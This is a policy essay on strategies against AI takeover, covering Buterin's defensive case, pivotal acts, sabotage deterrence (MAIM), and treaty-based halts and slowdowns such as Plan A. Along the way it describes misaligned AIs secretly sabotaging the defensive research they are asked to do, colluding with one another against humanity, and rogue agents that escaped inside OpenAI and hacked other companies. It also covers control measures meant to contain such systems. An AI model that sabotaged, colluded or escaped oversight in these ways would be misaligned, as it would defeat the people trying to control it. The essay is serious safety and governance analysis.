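In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts most of the scenario's premises for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He points out that the scenario expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people seem to have hardly any new defences when the AI releases its biological weapons in 2030. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters. Kokotajlo reposted the essay with comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), and a long debate followed.

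Buterin estimates that better air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing and quarantine threefold, and a modest boost to immune defences 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction. He thinks a 10- to 20-fold reduction would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles.

This is roughly right but leaves little margin. An outbreak dies out only if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Someone with measles infects about 15 people where nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction brings that down to about 0.8, but a tenfold reduction leaves it at 1.5 and the outbreak keeps growing. These figures hold only if nearly everyone has the protection, and an engineered disease might spread more easily than measles.

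Buterin expects defenders to beat hackers eventually, because developers could use AI to find the flaws in their software before releasing it. Against persuasion, he imagines each person having a loyal AI adviser only slightly less capable than the AI trying to manipulate them. At first, it might be enough for politicians, officials and programmers to have one.

Buterin hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would deter a superintelligence that already had a powerful position to lose, though he doesn't promise that people would win a war against it. For this deterrence to work, local authorities must control their own physical security, the AI must be unable to disable all their defences at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare.

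He still wants to slow down superintelligence, partly to give people time to build defences. But he considers it dangerous to race towards a single dominant AI, even a supposedly aligned one, because nobody else could resist if it turned out to be misaligned. For similar reasons, he is wary of treating all open-source AI as a threat. Kokotajlo agrees on both points.

### Who would build the defences?

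Kokotajlo also accepts that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*. His main reply is that the defenders would have no trustworthy AI of comparable strength. As he sees the scenario, the leading misaligned systems absorb their rivals, drive them out of business or undermine them politically. The researcher Abram Demski adds that the same AIs would be developing the defensive technology, so they could fail to produce what would stop them, or produce a poor version of it. France might protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to the robot armies of the United States and China.

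Davidson is more hopeful, because both a takeover and a large defensive programme would require years of building, so defenders might survive being six months behind. A company could also ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and get a separate list from human experts. If the AI kept missing good ideas, that would be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubts the evidence would be clear enough, since experts disagree about priorities and a biased list could pass for an honest difference of opinion.

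Having several competing AIs would not necessarily solve this problem. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote *AI-enabled coups* with Davidson and Hadshar, thinks that if all the AIs were misaligned, they might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replies that one AI could do better by exposing the others in return for a reward, and that human legal institutions would make the offer of a reward credible. Finnveden supports trying this but doubts that people would offer enough.

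Yudkowsky asks the more practical question of why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Even when a useful technology exists, people may not pay for it in time, particularly if the danger still seems remote.

Buterin makes a strong case that *AI 2027*'s technology would allow much better defences. His critics have good reasons to doubt that people could build them if misaligned AIs already ran the leading companies. The case for resilience therefore depends on both the technological ceiling and who controls the second-best AI.

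How far a defender falls behind the leading AI also depends on how technology advances. In 80,000 Hours' *Vitalik Buterin techno optimism*, a podcast interview, Buterin explains that a lead stays the same relative size if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate. If strength doubles every three months, a defender three months behind always has half the leader's strength. If growth itself speeds up, the gap widens. The worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies the leader's strength by 100 and leaves the defender with 0.5 percent of it until the defender makes the same discovery. A high technological ceiling makes leaps of this size more plausible.

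### What AI discovered and what still took time in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for cognitive limits because it depends almost entirely on thought. It requires no laboratory experiments, and a computer can check many proofs step by step. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, which suggests that AI has not yet reached these cognitive limits. Constantin says the results helped change Christiano's mind.

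This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI would far outperform people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, though mathematics may be one of those few. It doesn't test their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, where nobody can check an answer so quickly. It is also weak evidence about whether an AI could design a working self-replicating machine without many experiments.

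Hacking is different because an AI can gain power over real systems by thinking alone, without waiting for slow experiments. AI can already do damage this way. The agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May were hacking other companies by July, although they were not vastly superhuman.

Defence can be quick too, since developers can send a software fix to many computers within days. But they can write a fix only once they know about the flaw, and an attacker who finds it first will not report it. Many hospitals and small agencies also update their systems slowly.

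Kapoor and Narayanan call current programmes, such as OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, important but insufficient. They want experts to use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products.

Drug development shows how long physical testing can still take. On September 9, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a late-stage trial a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Better reasoning may produce more promising drugs, but doctors still have to wait to see how those drugs affect patients' lungs.

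An attacker would face fewer of these delays. Drug trials take a long time largely because they must show that the drug is safe and works better than the alternatives, whereas someone making a biological weapon doesn't need a regulator's approval. The attacker would still have to grow the pathogen and test whether it worked, and Luuk's argument about slow experiments applies to those steps. The ceiling on weapons could therefore be higher than the ceiling on cures, and defences that people can put in place before an attack, such as clean air and screened DNA orders, are more valuable than those they would have to invent afterwards.

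## Pivotal acts and deterrence

If attackers can strike at once and defenders need years to prepare, the safest course is to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. A developer might try to do this alone through a pivotal act, using its own AI to stop everyone else's projects. States might instead threaten to sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence. Both ideas assume that a fairly short lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage.

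### The argument for a pivotal act

The best-known argument for a pivotal act is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022. He spreads it over several items of a long list, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Many actors will soon be able to build AI that could destroy the world. Yudkowsky expects five more to reach that point within two years of the first.
2. Alignment is hard, so at least one of them will probably build a misaligned AI.
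3. A single failure of this kind kills everyone.
4. Agreements to hold back will not last, because chips are everywhere and better algorithms let ever weaker actors build the same thing.
5. The first developer to align a powerful enough AI could use it to stop all the others.

Yudkowsky concludes that this developer must stop the others before they catch up, which might take them a few months to a few years.

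His usual example is an AI that burns all GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on. He doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He thinks a much weaker AI would not work. He writes that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later. An AI that could stop every rival could also kill everyone, so its developer would have to get alignment right on the first critical try. Practice runs would be impossible, since people would notice a failed attempt to burn the world's chips.

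The argument for a pivotal act therefore requires alignment to be hard enough that some rival fails and easy enough that the first developer succeeds. Yudkowsky describes what survival would take, but he doesn't think anyone is on course to succeed.

If the first premise is wrong and only two or three actors could ever build dangerous AI, a pivotal act would not be necessary. Inspectors could watch every actor, and an agreement among so few might last.

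If alignment were easy, most of the other developers would build safe systems too, and the remaining reason to stop them would be to prevent misuse. But alignment would have to be very easy for all of them to succeed. If six developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of building a safe system, the chance that all six did would be 53 percent. At 99 percent each, it would be 94 percent.

If people could survive one AI failure, the first safe AI could protect them from other developers' mistakes. A commenter on one critique of pivotal acts suggests that this AI could help deploy vaccines, threaten to shut down any AI that attacked people, and arrange compromises between rivals. The commenter later noticed that this idea could fail because safety takes time, so less careful projects might overtake the safe one.

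If agreements could hold, governments could do the stopping, and the first three premises would become an argument for a treaty. But if nobody can align a powerful enough AI in time, a pivotal act is futile, and the remaining premises leave no solution. Anyone who gives up on alignment therefore has a strong reason to reconsider whether agreements could work.

### Who should do the stopping

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them probably will. But he denies that the first developer must therefore shut the others down by force. He argues that long before AGI, a company will probably have surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted them, and that those outsiders can then help regulate AI.

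Critch also thinks the intention does harm even if nobody acts on it. Departing employees might reveal that a company plans to destroy its competitors' hardware. The competitors would then fear for their property and even their safety, and would race harder to build powerful AI first. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, who might also come to distrust one another. In a later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive would have to wonder whether such employees might leave with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company.

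He wants humanity to be able to forcibly disable hardware running an out-of-control AI in an emergency, for example with devices that emit electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan this. Several states and companies could each build part of the system, so that no single institution changed the whole world at once.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thinks Critch's version sounds milder only because it is vague. This is a fair point, because a network that could shut down any computer would give its operators enormous power, however many institutions built it. A commenter with a career in hardware and software systems raised the more practical problem that nobody knows what evidence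 of a rogue AI would look like. The network might attack harmless computers in another country if its detector were too sensitive, or miss the AI if it were not sensitive enough.

Other defenders of pivotal acts doubt that outside institutions would listen. One says that people who think the United Nations could be persuaded generally don't favour acting alone. Another worries that involving more institutions would slow the most careful developer just as less careful ones were about to catch up.

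One participant thinks the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how smoothly AI develops. People who expect a sudden turn look for one decisive act and tend to overlook gradual measures, such as one that persuades 20 percent of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If it persuaded 20 percent of the remaining developers each year, it would reach about two thirds of all developers in five years but only 4 percent in ten weeks. Critch's approach would therefore work only if takeoff is fairly slow or institutions start well before it.

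### MIRI's turn to an international halt

*AGI Ruin* already allowed for an alternative to a pivotal act. Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by powerful actors would only delay the danger unless both hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. In TIME magazine in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, which would come close to such a stop. The organisation he co-founded, MIRI (2024), said in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it now wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

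MIRI gave two reasons for turning to public communication and policy change. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 and its predecessor were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about governments. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. At a forum in the US Senate, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking participants how likely they thought doomsday was. By the time of MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), communication and policy were its top priority.

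MIRI still believed that many actors would be able to build dangerous AI, that alignment was hard and that one failure would be fatal. But it no longer expected a developer to have an aligned AI in time to stop the others, and it had become less certain that agreements would fail. The second change was small, since MIRI called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and chose them because every other plan looked worse. These two modest changes were enough to move MIRI from mainly technical research towards campaigning for a treaty.

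The change partly supports Critch, because new capabilities persuaded some influential outsiders. But a worldwide halt would require far more than a receptive senator. Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, dissented from the new strategy and wanted more technical research to support safety standards, because she did not expect much regulation within one to three years.

A halt may also require force. David Abecassis notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that Yudkowsky's article called on countries in the agreement to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Governments would be enforcing a rule many of them had adopted, whereas in a pivotal act a single developer decides for everyone.

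### What a six-month lead is worth

A pivotal act requires a decisive strategic advantage, and a fast takeoff could turn a short lead into one. Suppose a developer automates its research and then works at 20 times the usual pace. Its nearest rival is six months behind and continues at the old pace until it reaches the same point. In those six months, the leader makes this much progress:

6 months × 20 = 120 months, or ten years at the old pace

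In AI, ten years separate the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 from the models of 2026. If the rival then also works 20 times as fast, it stays ten years of progress behind, even though it is still only six months behind in calendar time.

The result depends heavily on when the rival speeds up:

| How the rival speeds up | When | Leader's advantage, in progress at the old pace |
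|---|---|---|
| By its own research | After six months | 10 years |
| By stealing the model that automates research | After one month | 20 months |
| By buying access to similar AI | On the same day | 6 months, or about nine days at the new pace |

The policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Spying can therefore remove most of the American advantage, though China might still have fewer chips to run the model on.

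The multiplication also depends on the lead staying at six months. If spying, publishing and changing jobs all became 20 times faster, keeping a six-month lead would be as hard as keeping a ten-year lead is now. These activities depend on people, so they probably wouldn't speed up that much. A faster takeoff should still help the leader, but less than the multiplication suggests.

Ten years of progress in software also does not produce ten years of progress in physical weapons, because they have to be manufactured. Suppose the leader designs a new missile defence by the end of the six months but needs two years to build the factories and produce it in quantity. If the rival has the same design six months later and takes as long to produce it, the leader's defence is ready only six months before the rival's. The rival also has two years to watch the factories go up and decide how to react.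 A cyberweapon needs no factory, so slow production does not protect the rival against one.

Nuclear weapons may limit the advantage further. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (2025), Delaney argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's whole arsenal, because states can keep their command systems off every network, and that dozens of warheads might survive. Delaney therefore distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a state achieve its aims against any rival, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with almost no losses. A state that expected to win but lose several cities would have much less reason to attack.

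### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage, and conclude that rivals would sabotage the state's project before it succeeded. Knowing this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked.

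Under MAIM, a state could start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities, giving the other side a chance to back down at each stage. None of this requires a superintelligence, so MAIM avoids the hardest part of a pivotal act, aligning an extremely powerful AI first. MAIM is also less permanent than a pivotal act. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja hope it would hold for some years, until states could move to a system with better verification.

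MAIM can work only if states can see how far their rivals have got, know what would provoke an attack, and can do enough damage to matter.

A rival's progress is difficult to see. Spies can count chips and data centres, but Jason Ross Arnold points out in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that new algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost far less than its American competitors. A state that misjudges its rival's progress might attack because the rival was buying chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it might miss a dangerous breakthrough. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could not measure the acceleration precisely. A foreign spy might get more candid documents, but would have to interpret them without the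 staff's help.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the threshold for sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney object that a country could approach any such threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. Events in 2026 support this objection. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose steeply between February and August, but no point in that rise was an obvious trigger for an attack.

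Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. This shows that deterrence doesn't need an exact line, but automating research is harder to recognise than an attack on a power grid because it consists of thousands of ordinary acts rather than one conspicuous one.

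The third requirement is easier to meet for now. Frontier data centres are huge, give off a lot of heat and depend on fragile supply chains, so Hendrycks and Khoja think states could disrupt them. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games Abecassis describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress. Better algorithms could make sabotage harder by letting developers train strong models at smaller sites.

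Better security would also weaken MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should not want developers to adopt the highest level of security. So the stronger security that Christiano's threat model requires could rule out the milder forms of sabotage available under MAIM.

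### Would the threat be enough?

Even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that tried anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. But if those measures go beyond the AI project, the threat becomes a threat of war.

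A state considering sabotage also has reasons to hesitate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, especially if they were unsure that superintelligence would be decisive.

Takeoff speed affects both the rival's ability to respond and its reason to do so. Suppose a rival needs three months to notice a dangerous project, decide to attack and do serious damage:

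| Time from automated research to a decisive lead | Can the rival act in time? | Is there a lead worth fighting over? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | No | Yes | Sabotage comes too late unless the rival strikes on suspicion |
| One year | Yes, with nine months to spare | Yes | Deterrence has its best chance |
| Twenty years, if a lead appears at all | Yes | Probably not, because rivals can copy most advances | No single step seems worth a war |

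In the very fast case, deterrence may be worse than having none. Arnold warns that if each side thinks the other could win within two weeks, each has a reason to attack before it has good evidence, and each knows the other is thinking the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years to get from automated research to superintelligence. Deterrence also fails in the very gradual case, but less visibly. States have less reason to fear being dominated, but the danger of misaligned AI remains, and neither side has used its leverage to slow down.

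Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence. If it did, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. These are one person's judgements from December 2025, before METR had measured the acceleration at Anthropic. That evidence might make the Chinese government more worried, but not necessarily more willing to attack.

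Abecassis suggests moving the threshold much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can see these more easily than they can judge a model's abilities, and a state that acts at this stage doesn't have to guess how long takeoff will last. But states would then be deterring one another from developing advanced AI at all, and everyone would wait longer for some of its benefits.

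## International agreements to halt, slow or cap AI development

States could agree to limit chips or data centres instead of threatening each other over them. Negotiating and enforcing such an agreement takes years, so it can succeed only if takeoff is slow or governments start well before takeoff begins. The agreement also has to limit something inspectors can find.

### MIRI's four paths and draft treaty

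*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, favour one they call Off Switch and Halt. Governments would first build the off switch that *The Problem* also calls for, then use it to halt frontier development, perhaps for decades.

In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere else. Light-Touch resembles the present, with companies competing under little regulation. Under Threat of Sabotage, states limit each other's AI development much as they would under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

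The second column of the table gives the main capability assumption that each path needs. The other columns give Barnett and Scher's risk ratings.

| Path | What has to be true | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Dangerous AI needs hardware that governments can find | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The United States can align its AI and turn a lead into a decisive advantage | High | Low | High | High |
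| Light-Touch | Defences keep up with attackers who use AI | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals can see and damage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" means a harmful state of affairs that becomes permanent, such as a global dictatorship. The ratings are judgements, and someone who thinks alignment is easy would lower several entries in the loss-of-control column. The halt would still look safest, because Barnett and Scher also give it the lowest rating for war. That rating fits a halt that all the major powers want, but it is generous otherwise, because enforcing a halt against a country that refused could itself start a war.

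Barnett and Scher point out that even people who doubt that AI will be misaligned have reasons to want an off switch, since it would also help governments deal with threats such as terrorism.

In November 2025, MIRI drafted a treaty based on its preferred path. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track the chips that could be used to exceed the limit. It would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the limits harder to enforce. An international body could change the rules later, for example if developers produced credible evidence that a new system would be safe. The research ban is the hardest part to enforce, but MIRI includes it because a limit on chips would lose its effect if researchers learned to do more with fewer of them.

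### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, presents a policy recommendation as a story. Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues recommend Plan A, which lets AI keep improving, but slowly enough for safety research to keep up. In their story, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a scenario in which the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Companies declare their chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. All new training stops for about a year, but customers can still use existing models. By the end of that year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its AI computing power, and most other countries have joined.

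Research resumes in 2030 under new rules. Governments slow it whenever they need more time to be confident that the next step is safe. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, but customers' conversations stay private. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders because nobody can keep an algorithm secret or race ahead.

Governments also try to keep the process reversible, which is difficult because the world keeps making chips. Kokotajlo says in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the deal collapsed, developers might resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. AI would then improve faster than if nobody had slowed down.

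The proposed answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other side's military could easily reach them. If the deal broke down, one side would move to seize the other's sites, and the owner would destroy them first. This is deterrence by sabotage, except both sides agree in advance to be vulnerable. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reader who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the reason is that Canada is a soft target.

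In the Plan A scenario, AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2035, and governments halt its development at that level. For about five years, huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says safety during this period depends mainly on control. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he describes network connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries that watch for suspicious behaviour. He says these measures would not contain a superintelligence. Plan A therefore requires control to keep working until AI matches the best experts, and requires AIs at that level to be able to solve alignment, although the pause can continue if they don't.

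### Plans B, C, D and S

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four other courses the United States could take:

- In Plan B, it sabotages China's AI programme and spends the larger lead on safety.
- In Plan C, the leading company spends part of its existing lead on safety.
- In Plan D, companies race to superintelligence at close to full speed.
- In Plan S, countries shut down progress at the frontier for at least a few years.

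Lifland also considers C+, a version of Plan C with domestic regulation. The table gives the estimates that Hamamoto reports. The last column shows the range of estimates from five of the scenario's authors. The other columns give Lifland's own estimates, which assume that the United States attempts the plan from early 2029. Takeoff here means the period from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over.

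| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Rodriguez and Cox give a slightly higher range, 5 to 20 percent, for Plan A or something like it. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C and D.

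More time accounts for only part of the difference. Takeoff in Plan C lasts about five weeks longer than in Plan D, but the chance of avoiding takeover is 15 points higher. Lifland must therefore think that how developers use their time matters a lot, since companies in Plan D may spend as little as 1 percent of their resources on safety. Even Plan A has a 28 percent chance of ending in an AI takeover. In another 30 percent of cases, people avoid a takeover but don't get a great future, presumably in part because a few people hold too much power.

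The AI Futures Project ranks Plan B below Plan A because it could start a war, and because a government might carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown. Plan C gives only a few extra months to safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work. The project is more sympathetic to Plan S but expects that it would be unstable and that it would be hard to persuade governments to accept it.

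The ranking depends on alignment being hard and superintelligence being near. If alignment were easy, most of the gap in the third column would disappear. If superintelligence were decades away, there would be little reason to adopt any of these measures, and Mowshowitz agrees that people who expect that timeline should oppose Plan A.

### Whether inspectors can find dangerous AI

Plan A and MIRI's treaty both rely on the fact that frontier AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips. Only a few factories make these chips, and a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. Large data centres are visible from space and use enough power to be noticed.

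In *AI 2040*, inspectors begin with companies that own the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Within a year they account for everyone who holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power. They can't trace about 1 percent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records. Satellite images reveal half of those chips, and governments offer money and amnesty for the rest. Alexander gives a slightly less optimistic figure, with 98.5 percent of existing chips found. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring devices would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of a new data centre.

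This kind of verification works as long as dangerous AI needs more chips than a cheat can hide, but better algorithms reduce the number needed. Suppose that when the deal begins, a covert project has 1 percent of the computing power dangerous AI then requires, and that it never gets another chip. The table shows how long better algorithms would take to make up the difference.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time until the hidden chips are enough |
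|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 21 years |
| 1.5 times | 11 years |
| 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 2 years |

Plan A takes about ten years from the deal to superintelligence, so the hidden project would be too late only in the first two cases. A single discovery that made training 100 times cheaper would end the protection immediately. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project's more detailed model estimates that a hidden project would take more than a decade.

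Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress by getting most capability gains from larger training runs, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall a published algorithm. Publishing also removes the commercial advantage of keeping a discovery secret, which should weaken the incentive to look for one.

An obvious objection is that publishing also gives every discovery to the covert project. Publishing is nearly the opposite of Christiano's advice, which is to stop improving training algorithms until companies can protect them. One critic adds that secrecy was never the main incentive. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and other companies built their businesses on it. If researchers can still share ideas freely, they might find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware.

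Defenders of Plan A answer that many improvements are hard to copy. Some depend on huge libraries of training tasks or on software written for particular hardware, and others work only in very large training runs. One defender estimates that about 90 percent of improvements depend on scale. One participant in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power have been rare, and would be a greater worry only if people in Plan A put much more effort into finding them.

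That is a reasonable argument from past experience, but the agreement could change how hard people look for more efficient methods. Companies that can buy more chips have an easy alternative to inventing a radically more efficient method. Under a cap on training, efficiency might be one of the few ways left to get ahead. In Plan A, a vast number of expert-level AIs could also do the searching by 2035, so much depends on whether governments can control what those AIs work on.

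### The case for a longer halt

The AI Futures Project's preferred version of Plan S stops capability progress for at least three to five years, then lets it resume at a much slower pace than under Plan A. Supporters like its simplicity. Regulators would enforce a ban on training new AI until there was strong agreement that it was safe. Under Plan A, they would have to keep judging new systems for years, across dozens of companies, and a single bad judgement could be fatal.

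Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz, doubts that the expert-level AIs in Plan A would help enough. He thinks people who work with AI on alignment are likely to settle on wrong answers. He also thinks modern methods may be unable to produce a safe superintelligence, and he expects people to ignore this and press on. But he says attempting Plan A "doesn't look completely fatal", because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

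Lifland's main objection to Plan S is that the agreement might not last, with an estimated 35 to 40 percent chance that it dissolves or becomes much less effective within five years. If that risk stayed constant, the deal would have about a 39 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 6 percent chance of lasting thirty. A very long halt would therefore probably fail before it had served its purpose. Plan A would also probably fail unless the risk fell over time. Lifland hopes it would, because better AI could help governments monitor and stabilise the deal.

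If the deal fails after three years, countries following Plan A will at least have used improved AI for safety research during that time. Critics reply that AI is not good at the kind of research that alignment most needs. They also think "no new training" is a clearer rule to defend than a cap that keeps rising.

In Plan A, legitimate developers keep improving, so a covert project with 100,000 chips gives its owner little advantage, whereas in Plan S everyone else stands still and the project could eventually pull ahead. But a halt that also stopped most research would slow the algorithmic progress that a covert project relies on. If it cut the yearly improvement from 2 times to 1.25 times, the covert project in the table would need 21 years instead of 6.6. How well Plan S protects against covert projects therefore depends on whether a ban on research works.

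Some people would rather restrict the supply of chips. In one variant of Plan A, governments keep the number of data centres low and let algorithms improve more or less freely. Its proponent thinks this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. A more drastic proposal is to dismantle chip factories and their manufacturing equipment. Inspectors could check for new factories more easily than they could decide which research papers were dangerous, and countries would have fewer chips to race with if the deal collapsed.

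Kokotajlo thinks dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better. But chips hidden beforehand would become more valuable as everyone else's disappeared. He imagines talks about restarting AI continuing into the 2040s while a covert project slowly approaches automated research.

### Gan's model of a pause

In November 2026, the economist Li Gan published two papers that quantify these trade-offs. Both model an AI takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. They measure capability on an index from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress speeds up, so the first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half takes 3.

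The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe could occur in any given month:

hazard = (danger of having the AI + danger of improving it × speed of improvement) × e^(−S)

The danger from improving an AI and the danger from having it both grow with capability. A year of ordinary safety research adds 1.03 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces all later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been. During a pause nobody improves the AI, so the first danger disappears. The second remains but shrinks as researchers learn more. Chips also accumulate during the pause, which speeds up progress once it ends.

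In Gan's model, a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, equivalent to a total hazard of 1.39. Pausing for a year of safety research at the start cuts that hazard to about 0.49. The year itself adds 0.02, which brings the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent. This reduction is an assumption, because Gan took both percentages from the AI Futures Project and chose the rate of learning that would produce them. The AI Futures Project gave the 40 percent figure for a set of safety rules, not for a pause. The model is therefore useful for working out what would follow if a year's pause reduced the risk this much, but it isn't evidence for the size of the reduction.

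Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks why companies don't slow down voluntarily. Each gets the full reward for arriving early but counts only part of the risk it creates. The paper compares three racing companies with the same three under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
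|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06%, the others respond | 35% at the other two | Not given | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add no more than 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The pattern hardly changes if full-speed takeoff is slower, at 36 months, or if the starting risk is lower, at 25 percent. The rate of safety learning matters far more. If researchers learned nothing during the extra months, delay would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would lead to racing.

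The best time to pause also depends on how useful early safety research is. In Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a 12-month pause works best at the start of takeoff if everything researchers learn still applies to later systems. If only half of it does, the best starting point is month 2.1. If stronger AI also makes safety research three times as productive, the best starting point is month 9.2. Plan A's long pause at the expert level makes sense under these last assumptions, while an immediate halt makes more sense if lessons from today's systems will carry over.

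### How long an agreement can last

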